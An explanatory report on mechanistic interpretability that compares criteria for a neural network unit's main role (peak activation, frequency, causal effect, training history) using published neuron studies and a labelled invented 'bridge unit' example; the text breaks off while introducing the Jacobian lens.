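# How researchers identify the main role of a concept inside a neural network and separate it from secondary uses

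## What does it mean for a unit inside a network to have a main role?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps depend on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections, so no engineer decides what any particular part will do. Researchers have to work it out afterwards, usually by finding the inputs that activate one internal element, or unit, and then changing that unit to see what happens to the output.

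Many units respond to more than one thing. A unit that responds to bridges may also respond to phrases about bridging a divide and, occasionally, to dental work. A researcher who labels it "bridges" is making a claim about its main role, meaning the response and effect that best account for what the unit does in the network. Its other responses and effects are secondary uses. Choosing a label requires a criterion, and researchers use several that can give different results for the same unit.

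### How a neuron reads and writes

The language models behind today's chatbots are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. For every token it keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that researchers call the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

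*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the parts of a layer as reading from this stream and writing to it. A part reads by testing for a direction, which is a particular pattern across those few thousand numbers. The test is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. If the sum is well above zero, the direction is present in the stream. A part writes by adding a vector to the stream.

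Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time, and the neurons are in the middle of it. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogs what happens when someone changes a single neuron's activation, covers 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers.

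A neuron turns its input into a single number, its activation, and researchers say that it fires when this number is far from zero. In older designs the neuron had one reading vector, and a function called ReLU replaced every negative result with zero, so the activation was never negative. Many recent language models use gated neurons instead, which have two reading vectors. Write x for the residual stream as it enters the block (after a rescaling step), g for the gate vector and u for the other reading vector. The activation is then

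a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, w being its output vector. Training fixes g, u and w. Only a varies with the text. For this reason Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector": one fixed push, whose size and sign depend on the context.

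For large positive z, SiLU(z) is roughly z, and for large negative z it is close to zero, so g·x works like a gate. If g·x = 4 and u·x = 3, SiLU(4) is about 3.9 and the activation is about 11.8. With u·x = −3, the activation is about −11.8. With g·x = −6, the neuron contributes almost nothing, whatever u·x is.

A gated neuron can therefore fire in two ways, adding w to the stream when a is positive and subtracting it when a is negative. The two cases usually occur in different texts because, when the gate is open, u·x has to be positive for one and negative for the other. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and often describe each pole as if it were a separate unit. The choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u and w changes the sign of a but leaves a·w the same.

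Researchers can miss a neuron's main role if they look only at its positive activations or only at its negative ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w. Someone who collected only the texts with its highest positive activations would miss this role.

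SiLU also dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28. This small dip matters because it makes the neuron's activation positive when g·x is slightly negative and u·x is negative too. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found an example with *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of g·x and u·x. In the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B, one neuron's output vector closely matches the word "again". The gate is open and the activation negative 67.7% of the time, and the strongest examples of this state mostly precede an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". By the formula, the neuron is then pushing "again" down. Both dot products are negative only 17.3% of the time, but this less common state is easier to interpret. The neuron then pushes "again" up, and in the strongest examples "again" is often the correct next token, or at least a plausible one, as after "once".

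### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

The unit of study can be a neuron, but the usual alternative is a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that a "feature" may be a single neuron, a direction in the network's internal state, or a node in a circuit (a group of connected parts that together produce some behavior). From here on, this report uses the word in its most common sense, a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept.

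The usual way to find features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the internal states of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave the method its best-known early demonstration, at the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE rewrites an internal state x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f says how active that feature is on the input at hand. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero. So the dictionary of features can be large while only a few are active at once. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the SAE found 4,096 features in a block of 512 neurons.

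"Towards Monosemanticity" looked for features because so many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the paper's small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The most famous example, from an older image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own overlapping combination of neurons. If so, a neuron responds to unrelated things because it belongs to many combinations, and the coherent units are the combinations themselves, called directions, which an SAE might recover.

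Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. Bricken and colleagues gave a toy example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. A model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the standard measure of prediction error, is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that halves the options in every situation over one that identifies a single situation exactly. The model has only one neuron, so overlapping combinations of neurons can't be the cause.

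In 2023, results like these persuaded much of the field that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. That is now much less clear. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one model have one main role. Researchers need a standard for what counts as a main role whether they study neurons or SAE features, and Cammarata's estimate means little without one.

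### Four criteria

One candidate for a unit's main role is whatever makes it fire most strongly. This criterion, peak strength, is the easiest to apply. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, sort the examples by activation and read the top of the list. GLUScope, for instance, shows the 16 strongest examples of each kind. There is some reason to trust strong firings, because Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the model depends more on a neuron the more strongly it fires. But that finding is about strong firings as a group. The 16 most extreme cases out of millions of tokens may be oddities, so they aren't enough to establish a unit's main role.

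Another candidate for a unit's main role is whatever makes it fire most often. This measure covers the unit's whole range of activity, not just its strongest responses, but faint responses count as much as strong ones. The result also depends on the text, since a unit's most common trigger in news stories may be rare in computer code.

A unit's main role can also be defined by its effect on the model's output, whereas peak strength and frequency both concern the unit's input. The basic test of effect is ablation, in which a researcher sets the unit's activation to zero, or to its average, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. A unit's effect can be the opposite of what its input suggests. Gerstner and Schütze describe "depletion" neurons, which fire when a direction is present in the residual stream and then remove it. Such a neuron might fire when the model is about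 to predict the word "review" and make that word less likely. Calling it a "review neuron" would correctly identify its trigger but badly mislead readers about its effect.

Several of the 2026 studies lean towards defining a unit's main role by its effect. Tigges and colleagues treat a neuron's computational function as the main object of study and the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question. They argue that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning or several can depend on what a researcher counts as one concept, and that responses that look unrelated may serve the same computation. The "John" neuron, for example, makes the same contribution to the output in texts about password cracking and in the Gospels, though these topics have little in common. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John".

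The remaining criterion is history, which defines a unit's main role as what training shaped it to do. Philosophers of biology have spent fifty years on the difference between defining function by history and defining it by effect. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) compares the two positions. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. This is called causal-role function, and ablation is one way to measure it. Larry Wright had proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they exist because they pump. Later philosophers grounded Wright's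 idea in natural selection, so that a part's function is what earlier versions of it did that helped the organisms that had them survive.

The two accounts differ on accidental effects. Noses hold up glasses, but no one has a nose for that reason, so on Wright's account holding up glasses is not a function of the nose. On Cummins's account, it depends on which capacity one wants to explain. The accounts also differ on failure. If function comes from history, a heart with a hole in it still has the function of pumping but performs it badly. Cummins accepted that such a heart lacks the function. Researchers face the same choice with a bridge unit that fires on dental text. They can call the firing an error only if they think the unit has something it is supposed to do. If they judge by causal role alone, the firing is another of the unit's responses, which may or may not have consequences.

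A part's history and its present effect can also differ when it gains a new use, which biologists call exaptation. Feathers may have spread because they helped in mating displays, then kept animals warm, and only later served in flight. Millikan (2021), who defends a historical notion of "proper function", classes exaptations with the functions that Cummins described. Networks seem to have something similar. Cammarata reports a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The finished model may rely more on the neuron's response to the phrase than on its original response to the letters.

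Writers disagree about whether training is enough like natural selection for any of this to carry over. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can give a system functions, as natural selection can. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says that models clearly undergo something like learning, but that it is less clear whether they undergo the relevant kind of selection. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous essayist CarolusRenniusVitellius raises a related difficulty: to say that training selects circuits, one has to define both a circuit and its environment,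 and the obvious definitions are incompatible.

For single units, the doubt seems manageable. Wright's formula requires only that something is there because of what it does, not that it reproduces or competes. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight according to how a small change would affect the loss, so a neuron's weights have their values largely because of their past effects. Unlike a heart, the neuron itself would exist anyway, since engineers choose the number of neurons before training begins. Training explains why its vectors point where they do.

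A researcher can measure a unit's effect in a finished model, but tracing its history requires copies of the model saved during training, which many developers do not release. Many philosophers of biology keep both notions, using history to explain why a trait is present and effect to explain what it contributes. Keeping both seems sensible here too. Effect is the better default for "main role" because the phrase refers to what the unit does in the current network. History is separate evidence about how the unit came to do it.

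### An invented bridge unit

The unit in this example and all its numbers are invented. The unit fires on three kinds of text, and researchers have measured the average rise in next-token loss when they ablate it at a single firing.

| Text | Firings per million tokens | Strength | Summed activation | Loss increase per firing | Total loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Connecting two sides" phrases | 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
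| Physical bridges | 100 | 8 | 800 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Dental bridges | 10 | 9 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The unit's main role is figurative talk about connection if judged by frequency, since that accounts for 600 of its 710 firings (85%), but dental bridges if judged by peak strength. Someone who read its sixteen strongest examples in a million tokens would see ten dental bridges followed by six physical ones, and no figurative uses.

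Physical bridges account for 800 of the unit's 1,490 summed activation, which multiplies how often the unit fires by how strongly. That lead is rather fragile, since the figurative phrases would have the larger sum if they turned up 900 times per million tokens instead of 600. Physical bridges also account for 5.0 of the 5.6 total effect on the loss, or 89%, and the figurative phrases would have to be more than eight times as common as they are to match that. "Physical bridges" is the best label for this unit's main role, much more because of the loss figures than the activations.

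A zero like the one for dental bridges could mean that later layers don't use what the unit adds in dental text, or that other units supply the same information, so the model loses nothing when this one is silenced. The figure also measures only one ability, predicting the next token in ordinary text. A researcher studying how the model handles questions about dentistry would have to measure that separately, and might get a different number.

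Every number here describes the finished network, so the unit's training history could still complicate the account of its main role. Suppose saved copies from training showed that the unit first fired on the figurative phrases and began to fire on physical bridges only later. Physical bridges would still be its main role by effect, but that role would be an exaptation, a later use of a unit that training had first shaped for something else.

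The frequency result also depends on counting an activation of 1 as a firing. With a cut-off of 2, all 600 figurative phrases are no longer counted, and physical bridges rank first by frequency too, with 100 out of 110 firings.

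## What does the unit respond to, and how strong must a response be to count?

The oldest way to study a unit is to read the ten or twenty examples it responds to most strongly and look for something they have in common. This avoids having to choose a cut-off for response strength.

Language models now do much of this reading. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most automated work builds on a 2023 project that collected the activations of MLP neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The project gave the passages that activated each neuron most strongly to the much larger GPT-4, which wrote a description. Later projects changed the prompts or the choice of passages. One of them samples only from the top 1% of activations, sorts the passages into five clusters by similarity and describes each cluster.

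### One neuron with three apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that top examples can badly mislead. BERT is an older Google model that turns a sentence into vectors instead of continuing it. When the team ran questions from Quora through BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron opened with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who saw only one of these collections would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

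To find out how common this was, the team used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages written up for question answering, Wikipedia at large, and online novels. The "neurons" in this study were the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence, rather than the MLP neurons that most recent work examines. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction, and the rest were random.

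Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons (80%), but in only 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). So the patterns were mostly real, but they weren't consistent. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets of top examples for random directions (82%), about the same rate as for neurons. A random direction mixes all 768 entries in arbitrary proportions, and nobody expects it to represent anything. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a role at all.

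Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to several causes. The four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's internal space, so each collection's top sentences come from a different region. Sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things, so ten sentences from the edge of a region will often look alike, whichever direction the researcher is following. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. In the Quora data, the most unusual 1% accounted for 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted when the team removed them.

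The same study also found directions with a more general meaning by looking at the whole range of activations. The team divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but if the collections were independent, chance alone would produce this in about one pair in 13 million.

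A more varied collection of text should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its top examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and argued that a neuron's behavior means more when the examples come from at least two of them. It acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Shone and Dunlap list explanations that change with the dataset among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. But random directions were just as prone to the illusion, so researchers who replace neurons with another set of directions still need to check several kinds of text.

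### How much of a unit's effect lies below the top

Even with varied text, the top examples cover very little of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how little in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They ablated the neurons one at a time and recorded how the model's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a test set. Write I(x) for the change on image x, averaged over the two measures. The share of a neuron's total effect that falls on its strongest images is then

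share = (sum of |I(x)| over the strongest images) / (sum of |I(x)| over all images).

If every image mattered equally, the strongest 10% of images would carry 10% of the effect. These are the averages over all the neurons:

| Strongest images included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

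Each of the top 100 images matters more than seven times as much as the average image, but together they account for little of the total because there are so few of them. At least one popular description method used only the top 15.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can leave out a concept it responds to more weakly. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top images would not reveal its response to these animals. Neuron 140 responds to birds at all levels of activation, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

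Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations account for much more of the effect in a recent language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, and removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Some of the contrast with ResNet-50 probably comes from different ways of adding up the effects. Oikarinen and Weng summed the size of every change, so a slight improvement on one image and a slight deterioration on another both count, whereas such changes cancel out in a net figure like the rise in loss. The models and tasks also differ, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast is real. But even if only the top and bottom 3% of activations matter, that is still 60,000 tokens in every million, which is too many to judge from sixteen examples.

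### The Arabic-script feature, level by level

A researcher who wants to know how often a unit fires on its supposed concept has to decide, for millions of tokens, whether the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues did this with a computer program that stood in for a human judge. They picked concepts that a program can recognize easily, such as Arabic script, which has its own set of characters. For a string of text s, the program estimated

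log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ),

which compares how likely the string is in Arabic-script text with how likely it is in the training text as a whole. The score is positive when the string is more typical of Arabic script than of text in general.

A feature's specificity, which statisticians call precision, is the share of its firings in which the concept is present. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic script feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times what random firing would give, so weak activations carry information about Arabic script, although three out of four of them occur on other tokens.

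The rarity of Arabic text could explain much of this impurity. In a million tokens, only 1,300 are Arabic script. If slight overlaps with other concepts weakly activated the feature on one in a thousand of the other 998,700 tokens, there would be about 1,000 false firings, almost as many as there are Arabic tokens. Strong false firings would be much rarer, because many small overlaps would have to occur on the same token.

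The program can also be wrong. Bricken and colleagues studied another feature that responds to DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten of their random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, but at lower levels the program often disagreed with the feature. It failed to recognize real sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters. The feature's correct responses to these sequences were counted as errors, so a crude program can make a unit look less specific than it is.

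When a feature fires weakly on text unrelated to its main concept, this matters less if the effect on the model's output is small. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They therefore weighted each firing of a feature for Arabic text by its activation, and most of the resulting total came from Arabic text. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive for deeper models, where later layers can amplify or ignore a small activation.

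The feature does less well on sensitivity, the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires. In a random sample of Arabic text, it failed to fire on five instances of "al-", the equivalent of "the". A different Arabic feature fired on those instances. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the program was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the label "Arabic script" describes well when the feature fires, but the feature does not handle Arabic script by itself.

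Bricken and colleagues focused more on specificity because a unit's failure to respond to some cases of a concept doesn't suggest that the unit is polysemantic. Their method also revealed responses to Arabic script that top examples had hidden. When they searched the top 20 examples for each of the model's 512 neurons, they found Arabic script in only one example. The neuron that best tracked the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of foreign languages that included a little Arabic.

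### Donald Trump and the Titanic

Most concepts are harder to detect automatically than a writing script, so for most units people or language models have to label the examples. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a neuron that responds to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies. The neuron is in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. The researchers collected about 650 images that activated the neuron to different degrees, sorted them into categories by hand, and estimated how likely each category was at each level of activation.

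*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a neuron's activation in standard deviations from zero, calculated across the dataset. More than 90% of the images that activated one neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At weaker levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. To compare individuals fairly, the team searched for photographs of each person giving a speech at a microphone and took the median activation. These medians roughly matched how closely people associate each person with Trump.

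This pattern differs from the snow and dogs of neuron 136 because the secondary uses, Pence and Bannon, are connected to the main role, and the unit responds more strongly when the connection is closer. An average over all activation levels would hide this, as would a list of the top images.

The neuron's negative activations also followed a pattern. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. produced some of the most negative values. The labelled set had only four images connected with black or gay rights, so the team searched for twenty more, and these reliably gave values of about −3 to −6 standard deviations. Such values can help researchers understand what the neuron's weights measure, but ReLU sets them all to zero, so later layers receive the same value from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any other image with a negative activation.

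*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a language model with most of its weights set to zero. Before a function called GELU is applied, one of the model's neurons reaches about +3.9 on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and about −7.2 on "is" and "are". GELU, which works much like SiLU, turns −7.2 into practically zero and the neuron's average value, −2.0, into about −0.05. The neuron's output on "is" is therefore hardly different from its output on an average word, even though "is" and "are" produce its largest values by size before GELU. In gated neurons, by contrast, negative activations do reach the residual stream. Researchers should therefore measure the strength of a response at the point where the rest of the network receives it.

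Five years after the Trump study, its co-author Cammarata described neurons in language models that also respond more weakly to concepts related to their main roles. One such neuron fires on the Titanic and, more weakly, on stories of voyages in general and on steam engines and other technology of the period. In Cammarata's experience, counting weaker activations tends to add related concepts to a neuron more than it makes an understandable neuron baffling. This does not always hold, at least in image models, as neuron 136 shows.

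Many of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated firings came just before the word "boat". The software missed this connection because it analyzed only the text before each firing. A unit may well fire because of a word that has not appeared yet, so researchers need to see the text both before and after a firing.

Cammarata says that apparently unrelated roles almost always turn out to have an explanation of this kind. That may be right, but someone who expects a link and is free to look both backwards and forwards will find some links by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues guarded against this by mixing in random sentences without telling the annotators. The same check would show how often people can "explain" a Titanic firing that the researcher picked at random from another neuron.

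### Where to put the cut-off

Researchers disagree about how to separate the firings that count from those that don't. Some use percentiles, keeping a fixed share of the tokens with the highest activations. Others keep everything above some fraction of the unit's maximum. Cammarata prefers to trust the range that each neuron has learned and is somewhat against standardizing across neurons, but thinks that percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about. Here are the results for the invented bridge unit, which fires at strength 1 on 600 figurative phrases per million tokens, at 8 on 100 physical bridges and at 9 on 10 dental bridges:

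| Rule | Tokens kept per million | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 0.01% of tokens | 100 | 10 dental, 90 physical |
| Strongest 0.1% of tokens | 1,000 | All 710 firings, plus 290 tokens on which the unit is silent |
| At least half the maximum | 110 | 10 dental, 100 physical |
| At least a tenth of the maximum | 710 | All firings |
| Above the gap between 1 and 8 | 110 | 10 dental, 100 physical |

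A percentile cut-off keeps the same number of tokens for every unit, however often the unit fires. The strongest 0.1% includes too many tokens for the bridge unit and would include far too few for a unit that fires on every comma. A cut-off at a fraction of the maximum adapts to the unit, but it depends on a single example. If one strange passage raised the bridge unit's maximum to 20, a cut-off at half the maximum would be 10, which would exclude all 710 ordinary firings. Larger collections of text are more likely to contain such a passage, so this cut-off also tends to rise as a researcher collects more data.

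Basing the cut-off on the unit's own range works well for the bridge unit because its activation strengths have an obvious gap. Some real neurons may have gaps too. Goh and colleagues credit Cammarata with discovering that a neuron's behavior sometimes changes distinctly between medium and strong activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with little overlap. If this is common, researchers should describe each range separately instead of using a single cut-off. But many units' responses may weaken gradually, as the Trump neuron's seem to, and researchers then have to use their judgment to choose a cut-off.

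Another approach compares neurons with one another. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats the two poles of each neuron as separate units and counts only the strongest units in a layer on each token, about 50 in total. An activation of 3 might therefore count on one token but not on another where many neurons are highly active.

The choice of cut-off affects how clean neurons look. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in the open model Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP block by using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Their automated test measured how easily a unit's examples can be told apart from others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from the top of each unit's range, but their scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores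 when the examples came from the whole range. Many transcoder features closely match a single neuron but typically fire only about a third as often. Learned features may therefore look better partly because they have a stricter cut-off built in.

Weak activations are not necessarily noise. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent clusters, and they suspect from informal inspection that low activations can be as interpretable as high ones. A low score on examples from the whole activation range may mean only that one description no longer fits them all.

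A researcher can also choose the cut-off by its effect on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) set the limit at a 2.9% rise in loss, the figure from the study by Tigges and colleagues, and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A rule like "the strongest 8%" would therefore raise loss by very different amounts in different models.

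A loss budget fits well with defining a unit's main role by its effect, though 2.9% is no less arbitrary than a percentile. The budget also applies to the whole model at once, so a neuron that fires rarely and weakly could be left off the list and still matter in a few unusual texts. For a single unit, the treatment of the Arabic feature seems better than any of these rules, because Bricken and colleagues reported specificity at each level of activation, which lets readers choose their own cut-off and see the result. A study that needs a single cut-off should at least show whether the answer changes when the cut-off moves.

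### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

The token on which a unit fires is not always a good clue to what the unit responds to, although all these methods assume it is. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to general properties of the preceding text, such as its topic or variety of English.

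The method relies on attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each collect a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Six heads in the first layer spread their attention widely and pay little regard to what the tokens are. Gibson showed that their combined contribution to a neuron's input is roughly

p₁c(x₁) + p₂c(x₂) + p₃c(x₃) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens in the text, each p is a weight that depends on the token's position, and c(x) is the amount that token x contributes to this particular neuron. The values of c come from the model's weights, plus one sample text that sets the overall scale of the attention. Gibson could therefore rank the whole vocabulary by its contribution to a neuron without searching a large collection of text for examples.

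For neuron 704, the tokens with the highest contributions include "UK", "favour", "centre", "BBC", "Australian" and "£". The lowest include "color", "center", "program", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. "Isis" is also among the top 50, presumably because British newspapers often write the militant group's name that way.

Gibson made this ranking with the current token fixed as "the", which is equally common in both kinds of English. Each British word earlier in the passage slightly raises the neuron's input, and these effects add up at "the". A researcher who looked only at the tokens with the highest activations could see a list of ordinary words and conclude that the neuron detects articles, or nothing in particular. Reading whole passages would help, but the evidence is scattered, and purely American text would contain hardly any of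 it. A better test is to keep the token the same and change the text around it, for instance by comparing the neuron's activation on "the" after a paragraph in British spelling and after the same paragraph in American spelling.

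## What does the unit do to the model's output?

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the name "John" in texts about a password cracker and about a Gospel. If we sort its inputs by topic, it has at least two roles, but its effect on the output suggests only one, which is to promote that name.

A neuron's output is simpler than its input. Thousands of different passages can activate a neuron, but everything it writes lies along one output vector. Researchers can therefore start by studying that single direction, although later layers may use it in complicated ways.

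*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a unit can fail one test for having a single meaning, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs, but pass another, such as playing a single causal role. The "John" neuron seems to be an example.

### Reading an output vector as words

The cheapest way to find a unit's effect is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. It applies the model's own last step, a rescaling followed by multiplication by the final matrix U (the unembedding), to a neuron's output vector w:

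scores = U · norm(w)

When the neuron's activation is positive, it directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. When its activation is negative, it does the reverse. The "John" neuron works through its negative activations, so we would expect "John" to be near the bottom of the list for w.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the top and bottom 50 tokens of such projections and had it describe each unit. They compared these descriptions with the usual ones, which are based on the text that activates the unit most strongly. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. Neither topic is a good label by itself, but together they suggest that the feature contributes to phrases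 like "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

The team tested each description against the unit's input and its output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit if the description was right and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the team amplified the unit while the model being studied continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with each of two random units. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

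Descriptions based on examples that strongly activate the unit usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence were generally the best on both tests. Even so, the judge picked correctly only about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream and 45% to 50% for units in MLP blocks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that MLP units are harder to steer because each MLP block changes the residual stream only gradually.

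They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE features, using descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together, as with "war" | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

So the inputs alone would have given roughly the right label for fewer than half of these features. The 13% is harder to interpret because some of those features may just have had a bad description. A useless description could pass the input test by luck up to half the time, and the output test a third of the time.

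An output description can also help researchers find inputs that a search through text has missed. Researchers call an SAE feature dead if it never fires on the text they use to study it. Dead features make up as much as 29% of the features in some SAEs for the open model Gemma 2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the words that dead features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in MLP blocks. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker, and sentences written by a language model worked in only 12% of the successes. Some dead features can therefore fire, but it is less clear that they do much in ordinary text.

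The main weakness of vocabulary projection is that it captures only a unit's direct effect on the final scores. A neuron in an early layer may affect the output mainly by activating neurons in later layers, whose own outputs can be quite different. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from vocabulary projection did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones, which is consistent with indirect effects mattering more in early layers.

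### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It includes a vector's indirect paths to the output by accounting for what later layers typically do with the vector.

Write h_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ and h_final for the residual stream after the last layer. The Jacobian ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ is a table that records how much each entry of h_final changes when someone makes a tiny change to each entry of h_ℓ. This table is different for every text and position, so the method averages it over many of them:

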